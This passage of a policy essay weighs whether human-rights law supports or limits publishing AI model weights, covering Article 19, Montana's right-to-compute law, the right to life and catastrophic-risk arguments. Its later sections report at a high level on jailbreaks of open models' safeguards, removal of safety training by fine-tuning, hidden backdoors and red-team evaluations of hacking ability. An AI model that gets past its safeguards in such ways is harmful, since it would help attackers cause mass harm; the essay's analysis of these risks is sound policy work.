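The right to science also includes taking part in decisions about science. Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, applies this to *AI for All*, the national AI strategy that Canada published this year. Hubert divides the right into participation, access to benefits and protection from harm, and argues that governments have neglected participation. Canadians have had the most influence over where companies build data centres, but by that stage other people have already decided what the technology is for and who will bear its risks.

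In Hubert's view, the covenant requires a government to inform and consult the public before companies deploy an important technology widely. This duty falls mainly on the state, though companies may have responsibilities too. One-off exercises such as citizens' juries have mostly dealt with how to regulate AI that already exists. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Should we try to patent the sun?* similarly complains that the strategy promotes AI literacy but treats Canadians as users of AI with no part in governing it.

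Hubert's argument creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the right to science against restrictions on open weights. If the public has a right to be heard before a major deployment, the case for a hearing is especially strong when the deployment can't be reversed, as with the release of open weights. The right to science could therefore require a developer to wait for a hearing before releasing them.

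The legal basis for such a strict duty is weaker than Hubert suggests. General Comment 25 says that "some decisions" about research and new technology should be open to public scrutiny, and that policies should come from participatory processes "as far as possible." These qualifiers give governments a lot of discretion. Canada also has little control over most of the models that Canadians use, because foreign companies build them. It could hold a hearing about a Canadian developer's model, but a hearing about a Chinese model might begin after people had downloaded it.

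### Free expression and AI outputs

The second legal route is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders and through any medium. When states were drafting it in 1950, the French delegate remarked that nobody could foresee which media people would use a century later. *Toward an International Law of the Internet* (Land, 2013) quotes this remark to argue that Article 19 protects the technologies people use to communicate and find information, although it does not guarantee the internet as such.

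According to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, generative AI reaches over a billion people, and looking for information was its most common use in 2025 across six countries, including Argentina, France and Japan.

Aswad (2026) argues in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that Article 19 protects people's right to seek and receive AI outputs (the text, images and other material that a model produces) and to share them as part of their own speech. On this argument, the right belongs to the people who use an AI system, so the system itself doesn't need to have free speech. For example, a government that ordered chatbots to refuse all questions about corruption would be restricting what its citizens could find out.

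A ban on publishing weights is different, since people can still get most of the same outputs from a hosted version of the model and lose mainly the answers that the provider's filters block. A law that requires filters therefore restricts outputs more directly than a law that bans a download, so the required filters need a justification under Article 19. If a company installs filters by choice, no state has restricted anything. Aswad thinks companies should also respect freedom of expression, but this expectation comes from global standards of corporate responsibility, which are weaker than a treaty obligation.

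A ban on a model's weights also cuts off its outputs for people who can't use the hosted version, perhaps because the provider doesn't serve their country or their own government blocks it. A dissident who needs a model that works offline has a stronger complaint under Article 19 than someone who would prefer to run one at home, although an ordinary downloadable model would usually meet the dissident's need.

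Article 19 permits restrictions that pass a three-part test: they must have a basis in law, serve an aim on a fixed list, and be necessary for that aim, which includes being proportionate. ECNL (2025), a European centre for civil-society law, lists the aims as protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that oversees this covenant, expects a government to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression it wants to restrict. This standard is more demanding than the precautionary principle, so a government that shows a serious but uncertain danger could satisfy the committee on economic and social rights and still lose under Article 19 for lack of evidence.

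### Whether weights are speech

The discussion so far has assumed that Article 19 covers model weights. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) argues that it should be possible to treat every part of an AI model, including the weights, as information. Courts have recognised computer code as a form of speech, and models carry patterns and knowledge from their training data. Limits on publishing models therefore interfere with free expression and must be proportionate.

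American courts have accepted the first step of this argument but not always its conclusion. In 2001 a federal appeals court considered a website that had posted a program for breaking DVD copy protection. The judges agreed that the program was speech, because programmers can read code and learn from it. They still upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it. The case for treating model weights as speech is weaker, because nobody can read their billions of numbers the way programmers read code, although researchers can learn things by analysing them.

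International law makes the first step easier because Article 19 covers information "of all kinds," so nobody has to prove that a file of numbers expresses an opinion. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as quoted in a Council of Europe document (2026), similarly covers freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas" but doesn't mention seeking them. Weights are probably information under both treaties, but that only means a ban has to pass the three-part test. A computer virus is also information, and a state may ban people from spreading one.

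Open Future expected most bans to fail that test. It compared an open model to a book on setting up a biology laboratory, which a criminal could misuse but nobody should ban. It also argued that fears of existential risk were mostly speculation, and that a precautionary law would be disproportionate without concrete evidence.

The demand for evidence is right, and it matches what the Human Rights Committee asks for. But the judgement about what the evidence shows was made in October 2023 and is now badly out of date. Even DeepSeek now tests for cyber and biological risks before it publishes weights. The comparison with a book also leaves out a capability that worries biologists. If a model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong to someone who is growing a pathogen, it is closer to an experienced colleague than to a book.

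### Montana's right to compute

Some American states have considered a more direct protection. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights.

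A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. The law's examples include preventing fraud, protecting children from deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. It doesn't mention weapons or mass casualties, but the list is open-ended, and preventing an epidemic seems as high an interest as any. An early version of the bill was firmer about catastrophic failures and would have required operators to be able to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final version requires only a risk management policy.

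Montana appears to be the only state with such a law. New Hampshire came closest to passing a second. Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reported that the state's House passed a bill by voice vote, using language copied from the conservative policy group ALEC. The sponsor, Keith Ammon, said the bill would protect "any combination of logic gates" unless the government could show a compelling interest in stopping it. The bill then went to further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists it as failed. An earlier attempt to amend New Hampshire's constitution also failed.

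When Barkley and Chinault surveyed the states in *Right to compute explained*, bills in Ohio and South Carolina had not moved beyond their first chamber. Ohio's bill, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, was in a House committee in March 2026. Even supporters had doubts about its drafting. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, warned that a loose definition of "compelling governmental interest" could let regulators justify broad restrictions in the name of safety.

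Barkley and Chinault work for the Abundance Institute, which supports these laws, and they say the laws should guard against limits on open-source models. They want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing capacity. That is sensible for fraud, where police can arrest the fraudster and a court can order repayment. It is much less reassuring for a pandemic, because punishment can't undo the deaths, and someone prepared to kill millions may not fear prison.

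Whether Montana's law could block a ban on open-weight release depends mostly on who imposes the ban. The law binds only state and local government and does not affect federal law, so it would be no defence against an act of Congress or a federal export control. It would clearly apply if a Montana county banned residents from running a certain model at home, since its definition of computing resources includes software and machine learning. It would probably also apply to a county ban on *publishing* the model, because it protects owners' "common or intended use" of computing resources, and its definition of those resources mentions disseminating information.

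A ban by Montana's own legislature would be harder to challenge under the Act. The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or make an exception. In Hohfeld's terms, it gives residents an immunity against their county but not a secure one against the state. A developer could reply that the Act describes the right as part of Montana's constitution, which the legislature can't change by statute. Courts would then have to decide whether the constitution contains such a right, and the legislature's opinion wouldn't bind them. The state might argue that publishing is no longer a "lawful purpose" once the state bans it. Courts would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would allow any restriction to defeat the Act.

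In practice, the law has mattered most for data centres. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) describes a proposal for a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of voters to approve such projects, but county officials weren't sure they could legally regulate them. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair said. *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* (Volheim, 2026) reports that a local AI company sued the city in November over new zoning limits on data centres.

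A broad access right with a demanding test for restrictions can discourage officials from restricting a model even where a court might have allowed it, because they can't predict the outcome and may not have the money to defend a lawsuit. If a state health department had evidence that a model was dangerous, the weights could spread during a few months of legal uncertainty. Supporters of the law might see this hesitation as its main benefit, since it also stops officials from imposing bans on a hunch.

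### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the civil and political covenant protects the right to life. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee says that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private people and companies, as well as refrain from killing people themselves. The protective measures must not impose disproportionate burdens on the state. The committee also says that states must stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to groups and individuals outside government. Like the general comment on science, this one isn't binding, but the covenant binds the states that ratified it.

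Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI under international law. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but generally accept that the chance is above zero. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law, and therefore as shaping what the right to life requires. They conclude that states have a duty to act against the risk of extinction before anyone can prove how large it is.

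If this argument is right, a government that did nothing about dangerous AI would be breaking the law, and a user's right to access would have to be weighed against a legal duty as well as a policy preference. But the argument has several weak points.

Lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making the principle part of customary law, and only for the environment. States have accepted the principle in many environmental treaties, but they have accepted nothing comparable for AI.

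A "non-zero" chance is also too low a threshold. Almost any important technology has some tiny chance of leading to disaster, and so does almost any ban. If a government blocks an AI model that would have helped to design a vaccine, there is a non-zero chance that millions of people will die without it. To choose between these dangers, the government has to judge how likely each one is. The evidence that Druzin and colleagues cite is of limited help here. In one 2022 survey, over a third of researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, but people who agree that something *could* happen may still disagree widely about how likely it is.

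Courts have usually asked for more specific warnings. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. The European Court of Human Rights later held that Turkey had violated their right to life, largely because an expert report had warned officials about that tip two years earlier. A general concern about rubbish tips would have been a much weaker basis for the ruling.

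Finally, the conclusion is vague, because a duty to regulate AI could lead to safety tests, a licensing system or an international treaty, and states can normally choose the means. Nothing in the argument is specific to open weights. Much of it concerns AI systems that escape human control, which could happen on a company's own servers.

For open weights, a narrower argument is more convincing. If tests show that a particular model would substantially help a novice make a pathogen, the threat is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, much as it was at the rubbish tip. The government doesn't need a new principle of international law to conclude that it should act. The duty to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups also supports acting. This argument doesn't cover every AI risk, and it depends on reliable tests. The government's response must still avoid disproportionate burdens,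 so an argument based on the right to life also requires the proportionality test.

### One ban, step by step

A hypothetical country has ratified both covenants. Independent testers give 100 people without laboratory training a new model with its filters off, and 30 complete a set of difficult steps using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Only 10 in 100 succeed with the best model already available for download. The government bans publication of the new model's weights for a year. The developer may still publish its research paper, sell hosted access with safeguards and give vetted laboratories fuller use of the model. These figures are invented, but a government would need similar ones.

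The ban interferes with the developer's freedom to impart information and the public's freedom to receive it, and it limits access to an application of science. So it needs justification under both covenants.

A ban on an AI model needs a basis in law, so a statute should say which capabilities can lead to a ban, who decides, and how the developer can appeal. A minister's phone call would not be enough. Export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026, have a basis in statute, but a developer must still be able to foresee how officials will apply them. Publishing the full test results might help an attacker, so the government could publish the scores and the general method, and show the rest to judges and independent experts.

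A ban must have a legitimate aim. Preventing an epidemic protects public health and other people's right to life, which are both aims that Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows. It also promotes the general welfare, as Article 4 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires. Article 19 does not list protecting a domestic company from cheap competition, so a court should check whether the ban covers the models of that company's main rival but exempts the company's own.

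The **suitability** test requires the ban to reduce the danger, though not to remove it. The ban would pass if nobody else is about to release a comparable model. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model two months later, or the weights leak and spread widely, the ban no longer protects anyone and the government should lift it. Setting a good example would be a poor reason to restrict one developer for another ten months.

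The necessity test requires the government to consider milder measures that would work about as well. Licence terms and removable filters wouldn't, because someone intent on murder could ignore the terms and remove the filters. Screening synthetic DNA orders is a better alternative, since it makes the material for an attack harder to obtain without restricting the model. But if screening doesn't yet cover suppliers abroad, the government has reason to restrict the model as well.

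The developer might also retrain the model without the most dangerous virology data. If only 10 in 100 novices succeed with the new version, even after testers try to restore the missing knowledge, the government should allow its release. A ban on all large models would fail at this step, because the same test could identify the harmless ones.

Even a necessary measure can do too much harm, so the ban's losses must be balanced against its benefits. This ban most harms those who can't use a hosted model, such as hospitals that aren't allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and researchers who need to examine the weights. The government can reduce their losses by letting approved hospitals and laboratories run the model on their own secure computers, although each extra copy adds some risk of a leak. Most other users lose little in a year. The government can estimate these losses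 fairly well, but it has to weigh them against a small and uncertain chance of a great many deaths, and neither covenant provides a method for doing that.

On these facts, the ban would probably be permissible. It targets one model, leaves most of that model's benefits available, and ends after a year unless the government can justify it again. A ban that also ended hosted access would be much harder to defend, particularly if patients were already relying on the model, because General Comment 25 treats access to applications critical to health as a core obligation.

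Now suppose that 13 novices in 100 had succeeded with the new model, compared with 10 in 100 with the old one. With groups of that size, the difference could easily be chance. Under the right to science, the government could appeal to precaution and argue that weights are an application. Under Article 19 it would probably lose, because it couldn't show a precise threat. The ban must satisfy both covenants, so it has to meet the stricter standard. But the government still has a duty to protect life, and it can't ignore a possible danger just because the first test was too small. It could order a two- or three-month pause and repeat the test with 1,000 people. That would be far easier to justify than a year-long ban, because it would restrict less and produce the missing evidence.

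## Whether a right to benefit from AI includes a right to model weights

A right to benefit from AI would not by itself give everyone a right to download the models, because people often benefit from things they have no copy of. Airline passengers, for example, benefit from an aircraft without having its blueprints. A defender of a right to model weights has to name a benefit that people have a right to and show that they can't get it without the weights.

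### What counts as benefiting

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the broadest case for a right to benefit, and only one of their five arguments relies on human rights. Another is that inventors owe something to everyone because new technology builds on knowledge that people have accumulated over centuries. They say everyone has a claim to benefit *materially*, meaning that people should receive goods or services they can actually use.

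They call this claim "largely mechanism agnostic," because it sets a standard for any method of sharing a technology without choosing one. Someone can benefit directly, by using a model, or indirectly, through a public hospital that uses one. The benefit can also be financial. They mention a proposed "Windfall Trust," which would direct a share of the returns from advanced AI to purposes that benefit the whole world. A company could therefore satisfy this claim while keeping all its weights private. Publishing every model could still fall short, because people without computers that can run the models would have only a theoretical opportunity to benefit.

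One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's examples does involve open release. In 1959 Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent without paying royalties. Drivers benefited because those carmakers fitted the belts, and hardly any driver needed to see the design. Similarly, a person with a cheap phone can benefit from published weights if many companies host the model and compete on price. But nobody could use Bohlin's patent to kill people, as they might use the weights of a dangerous model, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that the right way to share a technology depends on its risks as well as its value.

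They also list, but don't develop, an argument from non-domination, which is that wide access to a technology may stop some people from imposing their will on others. Fewer ways of sharing AI's benefits would satisfy this argument, since a cheque from a trust fund doesn't make you any less dependent on the company that runs your AI. If a right to benefit does lead to a right to weights, it is probably because people need this kind of independence.

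### Having the weights and being able to use them

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes available models, which their developers have released, from accessible ones, which people can use. It describes access along three axes.

- **Resourcing** covers hardware and running costs. In early 2025, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, even in a compressed form. That is $200,000 before paying for servers or electricity. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips.
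- **Technical usability** covers the skills, interfaces and software that people need to run a model or build on it. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one.
- **Utility** covers whether the model can do what a person needs, including in their language. Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, while DeepSeek v3 supported dozens, including Amharic and Burmese. A Burmese speaker might get little from a free copy of Llama.

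The axes also apply to hosted models, and a free chatbot often does better on the first two than model weights do. Solaiman and colleagues point out that renting chips is often easier than buying them. But someone who rents chips depends on a cloud company instead of an AI company, and so loses some of the independence that weights were supposed to provide.

Small models partly solve this problem, because some already run on a personal computer. But the largest open models have become harder for individuals to run. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Computers later became small enough for people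 to own, but AI is moving into ever larger data centres. In practice, a universal right to the weights of the strongest models would mostly benefit organisations.

### Whether open weights democratize AI

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that open weights are no "panacea" for democratizing AI and do much less to spread power than their supporters suggest. Someone with a model's weights can adapt the model, but usually can't see what went into it or afford to train its successor. Open models differ in this way from Linux, the free operating system that supporters often compare them to. A programmer with the Linux source code can read it, change it and rebuild the whole system on an ordinary computer.

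*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operating controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Different parties control these components, and opening one does not open the others. Publishing weights can even make a company more powerful. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that outsiders improve the published model, and the company builds their improvements into its own products and hires people who already know its tools.

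Open models also differ from open-source software in how they are funded. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi, who sees good reasons to support open models, observes that open-source software thrives on contributed labour. Volunteers can't contribute a frontier training run, so the public depends on companies that can afford one and choose to publish the weights. A right to the weights of existing models would not oblige anyone to train new ones.

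In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came out in favour of "copyleft" licences, which let people build on a work only if they share the result on similar terms. According to The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing*, he thought the crypto industry had become too "competitive and mercenary" to rely on people sharing their code out of niceness. He also argued in his essay, on economic grounds, that where size brings ever greater advantages, only some pressure to share will stop one actor from eventually controlling everything.

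The copyleft argument is a good one for a large pool of shared technology, but it doesn't establish that everyone has a right to weights. Copyleft is a bargain among people who build things. A company that takes nothing from the pool has no obligation to contribute to it, and a person who only wants to use AI has nothing to contribute in exchange. The pool would also be useful without a few dangerous models.

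Solaiman's and Sharma's arguments show that model weights aren't enough to give people the benefits of AI or control over it, but they don't show that weights are unnecessary.

### What a host can do to its users

The case for a right to weights starts from the power that whoever hosts a model has over its users. The host can raise the price, read what users type, refuse their questions, change the model overnight or close their accounts. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, and that open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs."

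In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and other companies signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that makes a commercial version of this case. They argue that customers with open weights avoid getting locked into one provider and keep the knowledge they build up. The signatories have interests of their own, since NVIDIA sells the chips that people need to run models. They also ask for less than a right to weights. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which would protect a developer's liberty to publish weights, but they don't say that any developer has a duty to publish them.

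Price is the easiest of these complaints to answer without releasing the weights of the strongest models. Governments can subsidise hosted access, and cheap open models put pressure on expensive closed ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Users benefit from this competition even if one dangerous model stays private.

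### Privacy and local adaptation

A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company needs a model it can run itself, but an ordinary one may be enough. Nobel and colleagues cite a test in which Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. If the hospital did need a more dangerous model, it could have a gated copy.

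Individuals can't expect to be given a gated copy of a model's weights, so they have a stronger claim to published weights. Even for them, having the weights only partly protects privacy. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes running a private model at home and warns readers not to copy the tools and assume they are secure. An AI agent that runs on your laptop but searches the web for you still reveals what you want to know to the search engine.

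Weights also let people adapt a model to a dialect, a legal system or a local crop. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, but Seger and colleagues note that hosts may limit what data customers use and how much they can change the model. People who download published weights don't face those limits. But a group that wants a model to speak Quechua well doesn't need one that can design a pathogen, so an open model without that ability is a good starting point.

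Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets any censorship trained into it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open AI search agent, gives the example of a Chinese open-weight model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Users can retrain such a model, but even if it then passes their tests, it may still have unwanted behaviours or hidden backdoors that they didn't think to test for. To rule these out, they would want to know how the developer trained the model and on what data, but developers of open-weight models often don't disclose this.

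A public developer could supply this information. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus and disclosed its weights, training data and methods. Someone worried about censorship has more reason to ask governments for models like this than to demand the weights of every private model. Even then, complete independence is difficult, as the Greenhouse project used some proprietary and non-open components.

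### Independent scrutiny

The argument for openness that applies most clearly to dangerous models is scrutiny, because outsiders most need to check those models. The NVIDIA letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that letting more people examine the weights will uncover more flaws.

Seger and colleagues took this argument seriously in 2023 and asked how much access each kind of research requires. Researchers who measure what a model can do often only need to send it questions. Those who study how to change its behaviour need to fine-tune it, and those who study its inner workings need nearly full access to the weights. For each group, Seger and colleagues proposed a substitute for open release, such as outside audits, research interfaces with fewer restrictions, or gated downloads with a unique fingerprint in each copy so that leaks can be traced. They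 also suggested releasing models in stages and paying members of the public to report safety failures.

Seger and colleagues acknowledged that an early OpenAI trial of such payments drew over 1,500 submissions but revealed few problems that the company's own testers had missed. They also acknowledged that a developer that chooses its auditors can choose friendly ones, and that even honest researchers may have only "independence by permission," because the developer's access rules determine which questions they can study. They therefore suggested that a body representing several interests should decide who gets access.

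Some of these substitutes now exist. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the evaluators ran the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, so government testers can get deeper access than the public without anyone publishing the weights. Companies also sell restricted-access services, such as Anthropic's Mythos, but Anthropic chooses the customers. Government testing, meanwhile, is not much help to a researcher who suspects the government.

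This is a strong reason to give more researchers, including ones the developer dislikes, access to the weights of dangerous models, but not to give everyone access. A thousand vetted researchers could examine a model thoroughly, and another ten million people downloading it would add very little scrutiny but many more chances of misuse.

### Dependence on a foreign provider

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw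 within days.

The shutdown is the best real example of how users can lose hosted access. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 the next day, and no government could have switched off a copy that a British company had already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one hedge among several, alongside negotiated access guarantees, regional computing projects and running models on domestic hardware. Few countries could train a frontier model instead, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run such systems.

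A hedge doesn't have to be as good as what it replaces. A country with a good open model on its own servers can keep its public services running if it loses access to a better one, just as a hospital's backup generator can keep the operating theatre open during a power cut even though it can't run everything. The country needs reliable copies of capable models, which is a reason to object to a ban on *all* open weights.

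Cyberdefence is the main exception. The NVIDIA letter argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities, and an older model might miss flaws that an attacker's newer one finds. Woodward and Rogoyski take the danger seriously but add that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. For many organisations, installing updates promptly would help more than a frontier model. A country that needs the frontier model could ask an ally for a gated copy to keep in a secure data centre, where it would remain available if US policy changed. The ally might refuse, and a copy in another country adds a risk of theft.

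Open weights don't end the dependence either. A country that relies on Chinese open models needs Chinese companies to keep publishing them, and DeepSeek may stop publishing its strongest models.

### Exit from a provider's power

Political philosophers in the republican tradition call the underlying worry domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) defines it as subjection to "arbitrary and unaccountable power" and argues that AI already subjects people to it. Like the people ruled by Reglitz's benevolent dictator, Anthropic's users were at someone else's mercy even before the shutdown in June.

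*Digital Domination* proposes giving people ways to hold the powerful to account. For AI users, these could include a notice period before a service ends, a right of appeal and a regulator that can punish abuse. None of these requires access to model weights. Open weights instead let users leave a provider by giving them a decent alternative. This also helps users who stay, because a provider that mistreats its customers will lose some of them.

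Most people could threaten to switch to an open model that is six months old, so the threat doesn't depend on access to the newest weights. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months, while Alexander puts the gap at about six. But Alexander also says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers then stop publishing their best models, the gap will grow, and the only open models without dangerous capabilities may be old ones. Anyone who accepts limits on dangerous weights should admit that the limits could make everyone more dependent on a few companies.

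Some defenders of open models think this loss is too great. In Fortune (2026), the investor David Siegel accepts that publishing a model is different from publishing a paper about it, but argues that closed models also leak, and that they let a few firms decide what everyone else may build. He adds that governments don't respond to dangerous science by "classifying physics." But the United States has kept nuclear weapon designs secret since the 1940s while leaving most physics open, which is close to what people who want to withhold only dangerous models propose.

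*America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, goes further. It groups open AI with strong encryption as systems that "nobody can dominate," and accepts that they will empower criminals as well as dissidents. But people can still use a system that nobody controls to dominate each other. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated classified computers without negotiating a usage policy. Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted that the government not use its models for mass surveillance. A government agency that runs open-weight models doesn't have to negotiate such rules with the developer, so the people it watches lose whatever protection the rules would have given them.

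### People whom no trustworthy host will serve

All the substitutes for open weights rely on a trustworthy intermediary, and some people have none. A hosted service depends on an honest provider, a public service on a decent government, and gated access on someone who can vet applicants fairly.

Suppose a persecuted minority of two million people want to ask an AI about medicines, their legal rights and what is happening in the next town. The only AI services their government permits pass questions to the police. Foreign companies block the whole country, which Solaiman and colleagues note providers sometimes do. A public AI service would do more harm than good because these people fear the state, and they can't apply for gated access without revealing who they are.

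The simplest remedy might be for foreign providers to stop blocking them, but the police could still watch the connection. These people have a strong claim to a model that works offline, because they need it for some of the most basic purposes that rights protect and a developer that already has a suitable model can publish it at little cost. This is probably the most convincing case for a duty to release weights, as well as a liberty to do so.

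Solaiman's three axes help identify which weights the claim covers. The minority needs a model that runs on an old laptop, installs easily and works well in the minority's language. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips would be hard to afford and even harder to hide. A model small enough for an old laptop is unlikely to be among the most dangerous, and once one developer has published a good one, other developers have much less reason to publish theirs. The claim therefore supports developing better small open models, which may need funding, but gives little support to publishing the largest ones.

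The claim is harder to meet if the minority needs the dangerous capability itself. Suppose the police use advanced AI to break into its members' phones. A security laboratory abroad with gated access to a strong model could look for the flaws the police exploit, and the phone makers could send repairs to every customer. That would protect the minority without giving the weights to anyone new, but it would miss flaws in an app that only this country's government requires people to install. Publishing the model might not help with those flaws either, because the police would get it on the same day and have far more computing power to run it.

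Publishing a model's weights might be the only way to give a small country with its own data centre an adequate defence if both the United States and China refused to serve it, no ally would share a gated copy, and hackers with frontier models were attacking its hospitals. A developer that withheld the weights to prevent deaths elsewhere would leave that country's patients in danger, and offering hosted access would not resolve their complaint.

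## The case from catastrophic risk for withholding weights

A developer that refuses to publish a model for fear of mass deaths relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The model would give someone substantial help in causing mass harm.
2. Publishing the weights removes the safeguards that would otherwise get in that person's way.
3. Nobody can take the weights back.
4. Society's defences won't adapt before someone misuses the model.

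If all four premises are true, publishing the model exposes people to a danger that hosting it would mostly avoid. The argument is no reason to withhold the modest model on the rural clinic's laptop, because the first premise is false for that model.

### Help with causing mass harm

In biology, much of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since beaten them by up to 60%.

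Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practice as well as knowledge, so it is hard for developers to say when a model has become dangerous. The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model would help them.

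Hacking is easier to test, because evaluators can watch a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025. But the simulated network had no active defenders, which a well-protected company would have.

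The first premise therefore has better support for hacking than for biology, though a wave of hacking is a less obvious route to mass death than a pandemic.

### Which safeguards survive a release

The filters and monitoring that come with hosted access don't apply to a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after a release the only remaining safeguard is the model's own safety training, and that a little further training can often undo it. This admission is notable because some of them work for Zhipu, which releases open-weight models, while the others work for the safety organisation Concordia AI. Most people who want to misuse a model wouldn't need the skill to remove its safeguards, because one capable team can remove them and publish the modified model.

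Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but government testers have reported similar problems with other open models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, seldom refused to help AISI's evaluators with hacking tasks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and American agencies found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

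Hosted models have weaknesses too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. But a host that learns of a weakness can fix it for every user at once, while people who have downloaded a model may never install the developer's update.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Losing a model's safeguards matters little if the model isn't dangerous without them. OpenAI used this reasoning before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and tried to find out what those attackers could then do with the models.

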